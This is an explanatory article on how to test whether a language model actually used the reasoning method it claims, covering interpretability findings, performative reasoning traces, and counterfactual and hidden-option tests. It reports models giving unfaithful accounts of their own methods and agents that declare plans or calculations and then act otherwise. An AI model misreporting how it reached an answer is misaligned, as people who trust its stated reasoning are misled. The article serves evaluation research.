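# How to check whether a language model used the reasoning method it names

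## When the named method is not the method used

A language model learns to produce text by training on large amounts of human writing, and it picks up abilities, such as arithmetic, that nobody programmed in. Its answers often include an account of how it reached them, such as eliminating the wrong options, starting from a base rate (how common something is to begin with), or choosing the simplest explanation that fit. Such an account is a *method claim*, and it can be false even when the answer is right. People rely on method claims most when they cannot easily check the answer. A doctor who reads that a model reached a diagnosis by elimination will assume that it weighed the alternatives, and may spend less time on them herself.

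### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

The problem appears even in two-digit addition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for 36+59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked for a brief explanation of how it got that, it said it had added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3+5+1=9). The arithmetic is correct, and most schools teach this method.

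The researchers, who work at Anthropic, had also traced the computation inside the model. Their technique breaks the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that often represent something a person can name. It then maps how the features influence each other in an attribution graph. To learn what each addition feature responds to, they gave the model 10,000 sums, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. The model computed 36+59 along two parallel paths.

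One of them estimates the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92. The other computes only the last digit, but does so exactly. It matches the pair of final digits, 6 and 9, to the result "the sum ends in 5". Neither is enough alone, because 92 is wrong and one number in ten ends in 5. Combined, they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

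However, the model's explanation is partly right. As Lindsey and colleagues point out, the model has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers, as many people have, and it does use the pair 6 and 9, though only to get the last digit of the total. But nothing in the traced computation corresponds to carrying. The 9 in 95 comes from the estimate, rather than from adding 3, 5 and a 1 carried from the ones column, as in the school method.

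The researchers also traced the 95 in the conversation and found the same set of features as in the bare sum, so the conversation doesn't appear to have set off a different computation. The tracing method itself has more serious limits. It gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. The graphs also describe a more readable stand-in for the model, which copies it imperfectly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, reports that even on short prompts the technique captures only a fraction of the total computation. The trace therefore can't strictly rule out a carry step elsewhere in the model, but one would be odd, because the two visible pathways together already determine the answer.

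### Explanations before the answer and after it

A model produces each token by passing all the text so far through its network once. The computation within a pass leaves no written record. Each new token joins the input for the next pass, so a model can write down an intermediate result and then use it. The text between the question and the final answer is the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, and many current models write long ones.

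Claude was told to answer in one word, which left no room for a trace. It described carrying only after it had answered 95, so the description can't have helped produce that answer. An after-the-fact explanation like this can still be true, for either of two reasons. Some information about the earlier computation may reach the later passes and shape the explanation, or the model may give the usual explanation for such problems, which may happen to match what it did.

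A model's claim about its method may be true if it writes out the steps before the answer. If Claude had written 6+9=15, carry the 1, 3+5+1=9 before writing 95, those digits would have been part of its input, and the answer could well have come from them. The same explanation that was false when given afterward might then have been true, at least for the answer as a whole. The network would still have computed 6+9=15 internally, by whatever means it has.

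But a model does not have to use what it has written. Lindsey and colleagues also traced a problem that called for the square root of 0.64, where the model did compute its result from the square root of 64, as its trace described. On a harder problem, the cosine of a large number, they found it working backwards from an answer the user had suggested. Both traces looked equally like real working. A model may also name its method before its trace begins, for example by announcing that it will proceed by elimination. This is closer to a plan than to a report, and the model may or may not follow it.

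A trace or explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the answer. Claude's explanation of its addition is unfaithful, even though the arithmetic is sound and the result is right. If a model guessed and then wrote "I guessed", its explanation would be faithful but of little use. An unfaithful explanation is not necessarily dishonest. Nothing in the addition case suggests that Claude had the true account available and held it back. Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as having a skill without insight into how the skill works.

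### Where the gap comes from

They suggest this happens because a model learns to explain and to calculate in different ways. It learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, where people mostly describe carrying when they explain a sum. It learns to calculate through backpropagation, which works out how to adjust the network's internal numbers so that the right next token becomes more likely. Any internal method that gets the digits right will do. The explanation therefore need not match the calculation, since an explanation that mentions carrying fits the human text equally well whether or not the network carries.

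Anthropic puts this more cautiously, as something the mismatch may reflect, and it is best read as a conjecture. It is a useful one, because it implies a direction of error. If it is right, method claims should lean towards whatever method people usually describe, and should be least reliable where the network's way of doing a task is least like a person's. (Developers can also train a model specifically to report on itself, which would tie the two kinds of learning together to some degree.)

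Unfamiliar methods may well be common. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that language models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add by combining positions on it, much as one adds angles on a clock face. The interpretability company Goodfire studied how Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August. A person might count forward or picture the months in a ring. Llama turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February, within a single pass. These results show that the explanations in human text cover only some of the ways a network can do a sum, though neither result concerns what the models write about themselves.

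### People misreport their methods too

The people who wrote that text were not fully reliable in explaining themselves either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects the classic evidence. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best in quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it. In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for instance, a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected words (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box.

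They also retell an older experiment, by Maier in 1931, that comes closer to a method claim. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other, and people had to tie them together. The hard solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically thought of this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third credited the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a cue he had shown to be useless. All of these people credited the twirling and denied that the real hint had played any part.

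Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons judge what would plausibly cause such a response and report that, rather than consulting a memory of the process. In the study that best supports this, 152 students read a passage from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported. Yet 86% of those who had read it thought it had added to the impact, and students who had *not* read it predicted almost exactly the effects that the others reported. Since the students who had not read it had no process to remember, the others' reports probably did not come from memory of the process either. On this view, people's reports are right when the real cause is also the obvious one. People who report their reasons this way closely resemble a model that reproduces the standard explanation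 of a sum.

The evidence has limits, and the two psychologists listed several of them. They had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, they asked their questions seconds or minutes after the response, and shoppers might deny that position influenced them to avoid looking foolish. The psychologists did not claim that people could never report accurately.

Research on arithmetic shows that children's reports of how they solved a problem can be quite good. Psychologists had long thought that first and second graders add by counting up from the larger number, so that a child faced with 3+6 thinks "6, 7, 8, 9". If so, the time a child takes should rise in a straight line with the smaller number, which is the number of counts. Averaged over all trials, it did. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) describes an experiment Siegler published in 1987, which recorded both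 the times and the children's own accounts. The children reported five strategies, and most children used at least three. They reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of trials.

Siegler then sorted the times by what the child had reported on each trial. That model accounted for 86% of the variance in solution times on trials where children reported counting up from the larger number, but never as much as 40% where they reported anything else. Other measures showed the same pattern, and he concluded that the children had generally used the strategy they named on each trial. The established theory had rested on an average over several methods. But in a later study of 4- and 5-year-olds who were just discovering this way of counting, some children said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number. Both studies could tell accurate reports from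 inaccurate ones because they had a second source of evidence, solution times in the first and video recordings in the second.

### What a method claim asserts beyond a single step

Timing could help because a strategy has consequences beyond a single trial. "I add the ones, carry, then add the tens" describes a whole procedure, while "6+9 ends in 5" describes only one step in one sum. Someone who follows the procedure on 36+59 should also follow it on 47+38. If they forget to carry, their total will be ten too low, and this will happen only on sums that require carrying. Someone who combines a bad estimate with a correct last digit could miss by ten in either direction on any sum.

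A method claim is useful because it applies beyond the answers already seen, so a reader who knows the method can better predict how the model will handle new problems, including where it is likely to fail, than one who has only a list of past answers. This breadth also makes the claim hard to check, since many procedures can produce the same correct answer. In *Age-Related Changes in Children’s Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, Lemaire and Brun found that third and fifth graders used nine strategies on sums such as 34+68. A model may also have used the named method only sometimes or only in part. The children Siegler studied switched methods from one problem to the next, and Claude ran two computations at once and joined the results.

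A model's claim about its method also usually leaves out which problems the method applies to. Claude's explanation is in the past tense and concerns one sum, so a reader can't tell from it whether the procedure extends to three-digit numbers or to a sum buried in a paragraph. The procedure the network does use has a range that few people would guess. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" active in a column of costs, in a table of astronomical observation times, and in academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting volumes from 1959 gives 1995, and the model predicted that year. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction moved to 1998. A tester who relied on the model's explanation for the method's range would not have looked at citations, because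 dating one doesn't seem like the same kind of problem as 36+59.

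## Turning a named method into a testable claim

When a model says "I worked this out by elimination", it may only be using the word. It may have gone through the options in its trace, its answer may have depended on doing so, or something like elimination may have taken place inside the network. Evidence for one of these possibilities is often no evidence for the others, so a tester has to decide which possibility to test before collecting evidence.

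### Four levels of use

A model can name a method without carrying it out. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three language models write plans for tasks such as browsing websites and fixing software bugs, then work through the tasks with the plan in view. A rule-based program compared the actions with the plan. A run passed if the model completed every checkable step in the planned order, even if it took other actions in between. On three of the four benchmarks, the models' pass rates ranged from 12% to 45%. Pass rates were lowest for long plans. On one web-browsing benchmark, DeepSeek-V4 followed 73% of its shortest plans but only 6% of those with more than ten steps. Some of the departures were probably sensible, since an agent should change course when a page doesn't exist, but the plan then no longer describes what the agent did.

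A model can also *carry out* a method in its text without relying on it. It might settle on option C straight away and then write a good case against A, B and D. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for this pattern in nine models. They estimated when each model had settled on an answer and compared that with when the answer appeared in the trace. The two matched on only 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the model had already settled on an answer but the trace continued as if it were still deliberating. Cutting or corrupting such text showed that much of it was not *load-bearing*, meaning the model did not use its content to produce the answer.

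Sometimes a model relies on its written steps, but nobody can find a matching method inside the network. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a model finding its way through a small grid with walls and a locked door. When they gave it a stretch of reasoning from a different decision, its next move followed the transplanted text. Editing the model's internal activity while it reasoned had much less effect, even when they edited information they could reliably read out. The text was therefore steering the model, and they had not found anything inside the network that did the same, though a different edit might have. If Claude had written out its sum before answering, the carrying might also have happened only in the written steps.

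Finally, a method can be *present in the internal computation* even when the model has neither named it nor written any of it down, as when Llama added 6 to August within a single pass. A model therefore doesn't have to meet the levels in order. Reliance is the important level for most readers of a method claim. For example, a doctor who reads that a model ruled out the other diagnoses wants to know whether its answer would have changed if it had failed to rule one out.

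### Writing the method as a causal model

To test reliance, the tester has to define what "would have changed" means for the method. A convenient way is to write the method as a small causal model, which lists the inputs, the intermediate quantities that depend on them, and the output that depends on those quantities. The causal model describes the method and makes no claim about how a network might implement it. Changing anything on the list can change the answer in a direction the tester can work out beforehand, while changing anything else should not affect the answer.

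| Method | Inputs | Intermediate quantities | Output | A rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | A question and a list of options | A verdict on every option: ruled out or still standing | The option left standing | Recognising the right answer directly |
| Base-rate reasoning | How common the hypothesis is, and how probable the evidence is if it is true or false | Prior odds and likelihood ratio | Posterior odds, the product of the two | Judging by resemblance |
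| Parsimony | Observations and candidate explanations | How well each explanation fits, and how many assumptions it needs | Among those that fit equally well, the one with the fewest assumptions | Picking the most familiar story |

Suppose a question asks which of four animals lays eggs: dolphin, bat, platypus or otter. Someone using elimination rules out the dolphin, bat and otter because they bear live young, and picks the platypus. Someone who already knows that the platypus lays eggs can pick it directly. Both answer correctly, but changing the options would affect them differently. If an invented name replaced "platypus", elimination would still lead to it, but someone relying on recognition would have no basis for choosing it. If an echidna, which also lays eggs, replaced the otter, elimination would leave two animals, while someone who stops at the first answer they recognise would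 still say platypus. Reordering the options or removing the bat should not affect the result of elimination. The two methods also lead to different mistakes. A person who wrongly believes that otters lay eggs will be unable to choose between the otter and the platypus by elimination, but may never consider the otter if they recognise the platypus.

Base-rate reasoning has an exact rule, Bayes' rule in its odds form:

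posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that a hypothesis is true, before the new evidence, divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose one person in 100 has a disease, and a test comes back positive for 90% of people who have it and 9% of people who don't. The prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 10, so multiplying them gives odds of 10 to 99 after a positive test, a probability of about 9%. Someone who judges by resemblance considers only that a positive test is typical of a sick person, and might say 90%.

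If half of the people tested have the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the correct answer rises to 91%. A person judging by resemblance still says 90%. Because the two methods nearly agree, a good answer to this version provides almost no evidence about which one produced it. The version with the rare disease is a *diagnostic item*, a problem on which two candidate methods predict different answers or different errors. The causal model also implies that some information should have no effect. If brown eyes are equally common among the sick and the healthy, learning that the patient has them has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the odds unchanged.

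Parsimony is harder to define precisely. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl all arrive late for work. The bridge they all cross may have been closed, or each of them may have overslept. Either would explain the lateness, but the closed bridge requires one assumption and oversleeping requires three. Someone using parsimony would therefore blame the bridge, while someone who picks the most familiar story would blame oversleeping. The person using parsimony has to change their answer if the bridge turns out to have been open, but they should not change it on hearing that oversleeping is a very common excuse.

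That last point separates parsimony from base-rate reasoning, which is a plausible alternative here. Suppose the bridge closes on one day in 1,000 and each person independently oversleeps on one day in 20. All three then oversleep on one day in 8,000, so a bridge closure is eight times as likely and both methods point to it. If each person instead oversleeps on one day in five, all three do so on one day in 125. That is eight times as likely as a closure, so base-rate reasoning now points to oversleeping, while parsimony still points to the bridge.

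The number of assumptions also depends on wording, because "everyone overslept" could pass for a single assumption. A tester has to decide in advance what counts as one assumption. Sun and Saparov (2025) do this in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* by posing their problems in formal logic, where they can automatically score whether a hypothesis is both correct and the simplest available.

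### Finding the method in a trace

A model's reasoning trace does not always name its method explicitly, so someone often has to read the trace and decide which method it expresses. Researchers call this coding. People can do it using written definitions, but they are slow, so a second language model usually does most of the coding and people check a sample of its labels.

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, coded traces from a puzzle that can be solved by two methods, which they call permutation and elimination. Each puzzle was a table of trials that recorded whether each of 3 to 16 variables was on or off and whether an outcome occurred. Exactly two of the variables determined the outcome, and the model had to find them. In permutation, the model takes one pair of variables at a time and checks it against every trial. In elimination, it takes one trial at a time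 and rules out every pair that the trial contradicts. Both methods lead to the same pair, so the answer alone isn't enough to tell which one the model used.

The judging model, Kimi-K2, sorted each trace into permutation, elimination or invalid. On 100 traces that people had labelled, it agreed with them 86% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76. The labels also varied sensibly with the puzzles, showing mostly permutation when there were few variables and more elimination as the number of possible pairs grew.

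However, the labels depend heavily on the definitions. A model that goes through the pairs one by one, rejecting each that fails, judges every option. This counts as elimination under the causal model above, but Hu and colleagues would code it as permutation. Neither definition is wrong, but a tester who used their judging model to check the broader claim would reject many traces that satisfy it.

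Finer schemes are harder to apply. *SHAPE of Thinking* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes mathematical reasoning with eleven families of heuristics, including splitting a problem into cases, arguing by contradiction and working backward from the goal. The researchers divide a trace into stretches, each containing one kind of move, though a stretch can have more than one label. Four of them labelled the 1,598 stretches in 48 traces and discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

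The best of six judging models reached an F1 score of 77% against these labels, and the others scored between 65% and 72%. F1 is high only when a judge finds most of the human labels and adds few of its own. For checking whether a model used one particular method, F1 is more informative than Gwet's AC1, which measures agreement corrected for chance. The best judge scored 0.91 on AC1, but much of that score comes from correctly leaving labels off, because most heuristics are absent from most stretches.

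Some of the disagreement comes from the traces themselves. In one trace, a model worked out a way of counting numbers and then tried it on the numbers from 3 to 9. Different coders labeled this as exploring particular cases, confirming the result by another route, or simplifying the problem, and they eventually kept all three labels.

The labels are more dependable in aggregate. Across 1,370 traces, two of the judging models produced nearly the same mix of heuristics per trace, with an average similarity of 0.956 out of 1. Song and colleagues caution that this does not show agreement on individual labels. The labels may be good enough for comparing how often two models work backward, but they are less reliable evidence of how a model reached one diagnosis.

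The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used GPT-4o to judge whether a model had switched strategy partway through a trace. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with the majority view of human coders at a kappa of 0.79, but its verdicts under differently worded instructions agreed with each other at only about 0.73.

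A list of codes written in advance can also miss methods nobody anticipated. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) therefore derives its codes from the traces, in two rounds of reading. The models had to answer multiple-choice items from the options alone. In some traces, the model recalled facts about the options or flagged inaccuracies in them. In others, it guessed the missing question and then answered it, or relied on shallow cues. A list containing only "elimination" and "recognition" would not have covered several of these methods.

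### Checking whether the text carries out the method

A code records which method a trace appears to contain, but does not necessarily show whether the model carried it out properly. In *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) matched solutions to 4,895 mathematics problems with a library of 30 strategies. They note that their comparison concerns which strategies appear, not how well the solver executed them. To assess execution, someone has to check the working against the causal model.

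For elimination, the tester checks that the trace gives a verdict on each option, with a reason. Calling B implausible is not much of a reason, and *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) counts only active refutation that draws on the specifics of the case. The answer must then be the only option not ruled out. If a trace rules out A and B, never mentions D and picks C, the model has not eliminated D, even if C is correct.

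For base-rate reasoning, the tester can redo the calculation with the model's own numbers. *BASIL* (2025) takes a model's stated prior and likelihoods, calculates the posterior using Bayes' rule, and compares it with the posterior the model gave. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) does something similar with ratios, correlating the expected changes with the observed ones. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out that the stated probabilities must first be coherent. If a model gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 70% and 60%, the total exceeds 100%, so the tester has no sensible prior to use.

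In the disease example, a model might state the 1% base rate and both test figures in its trace, then conclude that the patient has an 85% chance of being ill. It has mentioned the base rate without using it. A match between the conclusion and the stated figures is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because the model could have produced the answer first and then chosen likelihoods that lead to it.

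Some methods allow a stricter check, because every intermediate state has one correct value. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, gave models an explicit rule for adding two numbers. The model had to add the last digits and any carry, write down the resulting digit, drop the last digits and repeat until nothing was left. It also had to write out the state after every step. On 100 pairs of five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 sums right, but it executed the rule correctly for only 24 of those. Some of the faulty traces behind the other 66 may contain slips in writing down a state rather than a different method, and the pattern of errors would help to tell the two apart.

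When a language model does the checking, it might approve anything that looks plausible, so the tester needs a control. *AURAL* (2026) describes a good one. A judging model rated whether 300 dialogue responses carried out the plans in their traces, and rated 91.3% as fully executed. It then rated the same plans paired with random responses from other examples, and rated only 6.0% as fully executed. But it rated 31% of the random pairs as partly executed, compared with 8% of the real ones, so a "partly executed" rating is very weak evidence that a response carried out its plan. Even a "fully executed" rating doesn't show that the plan shaped the response.

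### When the action does not follow from the calculation

When a model takes actions, we can also check whether each action follows from the reasoning before it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google. The model had 50 presses to earn as much as possible from a set of buttons, each of which paid random amounts around an unknown average. A standard algorithm for this problem, upper confidence bound (UCB), scores each button by its average payout so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons with fewer presses. Untried buttons have an infinite score, so they come first. The researchers instructed the model to write down the algorithm, compute the scores and act on them.

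A calculation counted as correct if it ranked the right button first, even if the arithmetic was slightly off. By that standard, 87% of the calculations were correct. But when its calculation was correct, the model chose the top-scoring button only 21% of the time. In 58% of these cases it made the greedy choice, which was the best-scoring button among those it had already tried.

These figures are somewhat uncertain. The paper's introduction gives 64% for greedy choices, and its appendix gives 89% for correct calculations. The 58% and 21% may also be shares of all presses, which would make them about 67% and 24% of the presses with a correct calculation. On any of these readings, the model followed its own correct calculation at most about a quarter of the time.

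One of its responses shows how this happened. The model had pressed the blue button four times and the green one seven times, and had never tried the rest. It gave blue a score of 1.17, green 1.47 and the others infinity. Its own formula gives about 1.58 for blue and 1.62 for green, so it had those two scores wrong but in the right order. It then declared green the highest and pressed it. In its closing explanation, it acknowledged that the untried buttons had infinite scores and high priority, but said that green's score was high enough to justify another try.

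The model named UCB and carried out most of it in the text, but then stayed with the best button so far, which is the choice a rival method would produce. The choice alone can't show whether the model ignored its scores or compared the two finite ones and dropped the infinite ones.

The gap also appears in models other than Gemma. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When its reasoning was correct, the model took the correct action 41.6% of the time, but its reasoning was correct on only 13.7% of steps. Models trained to reason at length can do far better. On tasks that required an external tool, *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) measured how much more often a model identified the need for the tool without using it than used it without identifying the need. The difference was 42.6 percentage points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 2.0 for the version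 that reasons first. Because this is a net figure, it could be near zero even if both kinds of mismatch occurred.

Comparisons between knowing and doing can also mislead because some situations are harder to act on than others. In *STOCKTAKE* (2026), models had to keep a simulated business in stock. They ran out more often in difficult weeks that they had diagnosed correctly than in those they had not, partly because the diagnosed weeks were more severe. This is less of a problem for the button test, since pressing an untried button is no harder than pressing a familiar one.

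### Many rules fit the same answers

A well-known philosophical objection is that passing every one of these checks still would not show which rule a model follows. Saul Kripke, in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, discusses someone who has never added a number as large as 57. All of this person's past sums fit the rule *plus*, but they also fit *quus*, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The person now answers 125 to 68+57. Kripke's imagined sceptic argues that nothing in the person's past use of "plus" makes 125 the right answer rather than 5.

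Barman and colleagues argue that a good benchmark score cannot establish that a language model has acquired a general rule, because a benchmark is a finite list of cases. The same argument applies to claims about a model's method. A model that has ruled out the wrong options on every question so far might be following the rule "eliminate if there are five options or fewer, otherwise pick the longest".

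One response is that a trained network's disposition to answer new cases in a particular way settles which rule it follows. Barman and colleagues reply that the problem returns, because one can ask how anybody knows the disposition is to add and not to "quadd". Kripke's answer was that a community keeps people to a rule by correcting them, but a benchmark only compares a model's answers with a fixed record of past judgments. Barman and colleagues propose testing whether models can form a general rule and keep applying it as problems get larger. This is more demanding than a set of similar problems, but it is still finite, so a model that followed a version of quus with a threshold above the largest problem tested would pass.

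The objection succeeds against anyone who says that a test has identified *the* method. Testers can settle for the weaker conclusion that one method on a list of rivals fits best over a stated range of problems. A single sum with a number above 57 distinguishes plus from quus. It doesn't exclude a rule that changes at 1,000, but a tester with a reason to worry about that rule can add it to the list and try a larger number.

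Most quus-like rules can be left off the list, because nothing in training would lead a network to learn a rule that changes at 57. The exception is a method that works up to the sizes seen in training and fails beyond them. When Barman and colleagues tested addition on models whose training range they knew, accuracy was nearly perfect inside that range and collapsed outside it.

A fall in accuracy is not enough to show that a model has stopped following a method. With the supplied addition rule, Qwen3-32B went from 90% correct on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers. A model that followed the rule throughout, with a constant chance of a slip on each digit, would also get worse. If it got 90% of five-digit sums right, it should get 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of 35-digit sums right, which is fairly close to the observed 39%. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which got 82%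 on five digits, predicts 25% on 35 digits. It scored 0%, so a constant slip rate can't fully explain its decline. For Qwen, the written states are better evidence than the totals, since most of its correct five-digit sums did not come from the rule.

To be testable, a claim about a model's method should state which questions it covers and which other methods it rules out. For example, "The model used elimination" could become "On biology questions with four options, the model relies on ruling out the wrong options and does not simply recognise the right one." If a tester then replaces one of the wrong options with a second correct answer, the model should start dividing its answers between the two correct options. If it keeps giving the original answer every time, that counts against the claim for that kind of question, even if the eliminations in its traces look thorough.

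## Changing the problem to tell methods apart

Replacing a wrong option with a second correct answer produces a *counterfactual pair*, two versions of a problem that differ in one chosen respect. A tester can then attribute a change in the answer to that difference. If the candidate methods lead to different answers on the new version, that version is also a diagnostic item.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro saw four answer options without the question: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. The missing question asked which would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). Gemini correctly chose the car engine, explaining in its trace that the other items belong in a kitchen. The researchers then replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer but belongs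 in a kitchen. Gemini now chose the glass bottle as the odd one out. If it had worked out the missing question, it should have chosen the stove, so the switch is evidence that it used the method in its trace, at least for this item.

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained small networks to complete made-up multiplication facts. Each letter stands for an element of a group, a set with its own multiplication rule, and the letters change meaning from one list of facts to the next. A network could work out many of the facts in more than one way. To complete "dp =", it might copy "dp = p" from earlier in the list, or it might use "dc = c" to infer that d leaves other elements unchanged, as 1 does in ordinary multiplication, so dp must be p. When both facts are on the list, a correct answer could have come from either method.

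They therefore built five sets of problems, each supplying the facts that one method needs. They removed any fact the network could copy, except in the sets meant to test copying. One set required elimination. Multiplying x by two different elements of a group never gives the same result, so "xb = g" rules out g as the answer to "xy =", and enough such facts leave a single candidate. With 50 facts on the list, the network solved 97% of the elimination problems but only 60% of the problems that required chaining several facts together.

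These scores show which methods the network can use when it can't copy. A tester needs diagnostic items to find out which method a model uses when several would work.

### Hiding the correct option

To test for elimination, a tester can withhold the text of the correct option, which works like the invented name in the platypus example. If the options are a dolphin, a bat, an otter and "[text withheld]", a model that eliminates wrong options can still choose the hidden one, while a model that works by recognising the right answer must guess.

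As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a model using elimination would choose the hidden option 90% of the time, allowing for some slips, and a guessing model 25% of the time. On 20 such questions, the model under test chooses the hidden option 18 times. The likelihood ratio is then

(0.9 / 0.25)¹⁸ × (0.1 / 0.75)² ≈ 1.8 × 10⁸

The result is about 180 million times as probable if the model eliminates as if it guesses. This figure depends on the two assumed rates, and 25% is often too low for guessing. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) reports that in many benchmarks the options alone contain enough information for most models to beat random guessing. *Test-Time Reasoners* reports that GPT-5 still got 55.7% right on a school science benchmark when the questions were hidden. If a model could guess the hidden option that often, from signs that the visible ones were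 written as wrong answers, 18 out of 20 would give a likelihood ratio of only about 290.

A model might also choose the hidden option because it looks different from the rest. To check for this, the tester needs controls in which the hidden option is wrong and the correct one is visible. A model that uses elimination should now choose the visible answer, while a model that picks the hidden option for its appearance will pick it again. If the model picks the hidden option in 18 of 20 test questions and 18 of 20 controls, the test gives no evidence that it used elimination. Another control removes the correct option entirely, as *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) does for a different purpose. Elimination then rules out every option, and the model should say that none is correct if it is allowed to.

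Some models could pass all of these tests by recalling the answer before considering the options. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might recall Canberra, fail to find it on the list, and infer that it must be the hidden option, without judging Sydney or Melbourne separately. Questions such as "Which of these animals lays eggs?" reduce this problem because too many animals lay eggs for the model to settle on one in advance.

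The closest large experiment is in *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025). It replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers", which made that the correct choice. On MMLU, a public benchmark of exam questions, the models lost 57% of their accuracy on average. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%.

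Sánchez Salido and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models had relied on memory. But 9% is far below chance, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must have been avoiding the new option. As they point out, "none of the others" appears often in exams but is seldom right. It was right in every one of their altered questions, so the experiment can't distinguish poor elimination from a learned bias against the phrase. The high scores are easier to interpret, because o3-mini could hardly have reached 65% despite that bias without either ruling out the other options or detecting that the answer it expected was missing.

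Models sometimes also calculate the right answer but fail to select the correct option. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025), some models calculated the right number but, when it wasn't among the options, kept recalculating to match one of the listed numbers instead of choosing "Something else". This happened in about 29% of Gemma's multiple-choice outputs and 14% of Llama's.

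Researchers have also told models to answer by elimination and measured how well they do it. In *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) gave GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Falcon questions with two options and asked for either the right one or the wrong one. The two tasks are logically equivalent, but every model was less accurate at picking the wrong option on every dataset. On science questions with written reasoning, GPT-3.5's answers to the two tasks agreed 85.5% of the time, compared with 97% when it was asked for the right option twice. When LLaMA-2 eliminated options one by one from longer lists, its accuracy fell with each round.

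Those models are now old, and the gap narrowed as they got larger, but it has not disappeared everywhere. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, telling them to reject three options and choose the one left. In one condition, this lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, from 64.9% to 52.8%. Its higher score on ordinary prompts therefore can't come from elimination, at least not the way it eliminates options when told to. If it said "I ruled out the others" after an ordinary answer, we would have good reason to doubt it.

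### Changing the base rate

To test base-rate reasoning, the tester changes the base rate and keeps the evidence the same. In the disease example, where the likelihood ratio was 10, raising the share of people with the disease from 1% to 10% should raise the probability after a positive test from 9.2% to 52.6%.

With more than two versions, the tester can measure how much weight the base rate gets. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

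log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio)

The tester plots the model's posterior log-odds against the prior log-odds and fits a regression line. The slope is 1 if the model fully uses the base rate and 0 if it ignores it. The priors in this table are invented for illustration, and the likelihood ratio is always 10.

| People with the disease | Full use (slope 1) | Half weight (slope 0.5) | Neglect (slope 0) |
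|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 77% | 91% |
| 50% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 90% | 98.9% | 97% | 91% |

The tester should vary the strength of the evidence (the likelihood ratio) as well, because a model that ignored the test result and repeated the base rate would also have a slope of 1. That model's answers wouldn't change with the likelihood ratio.

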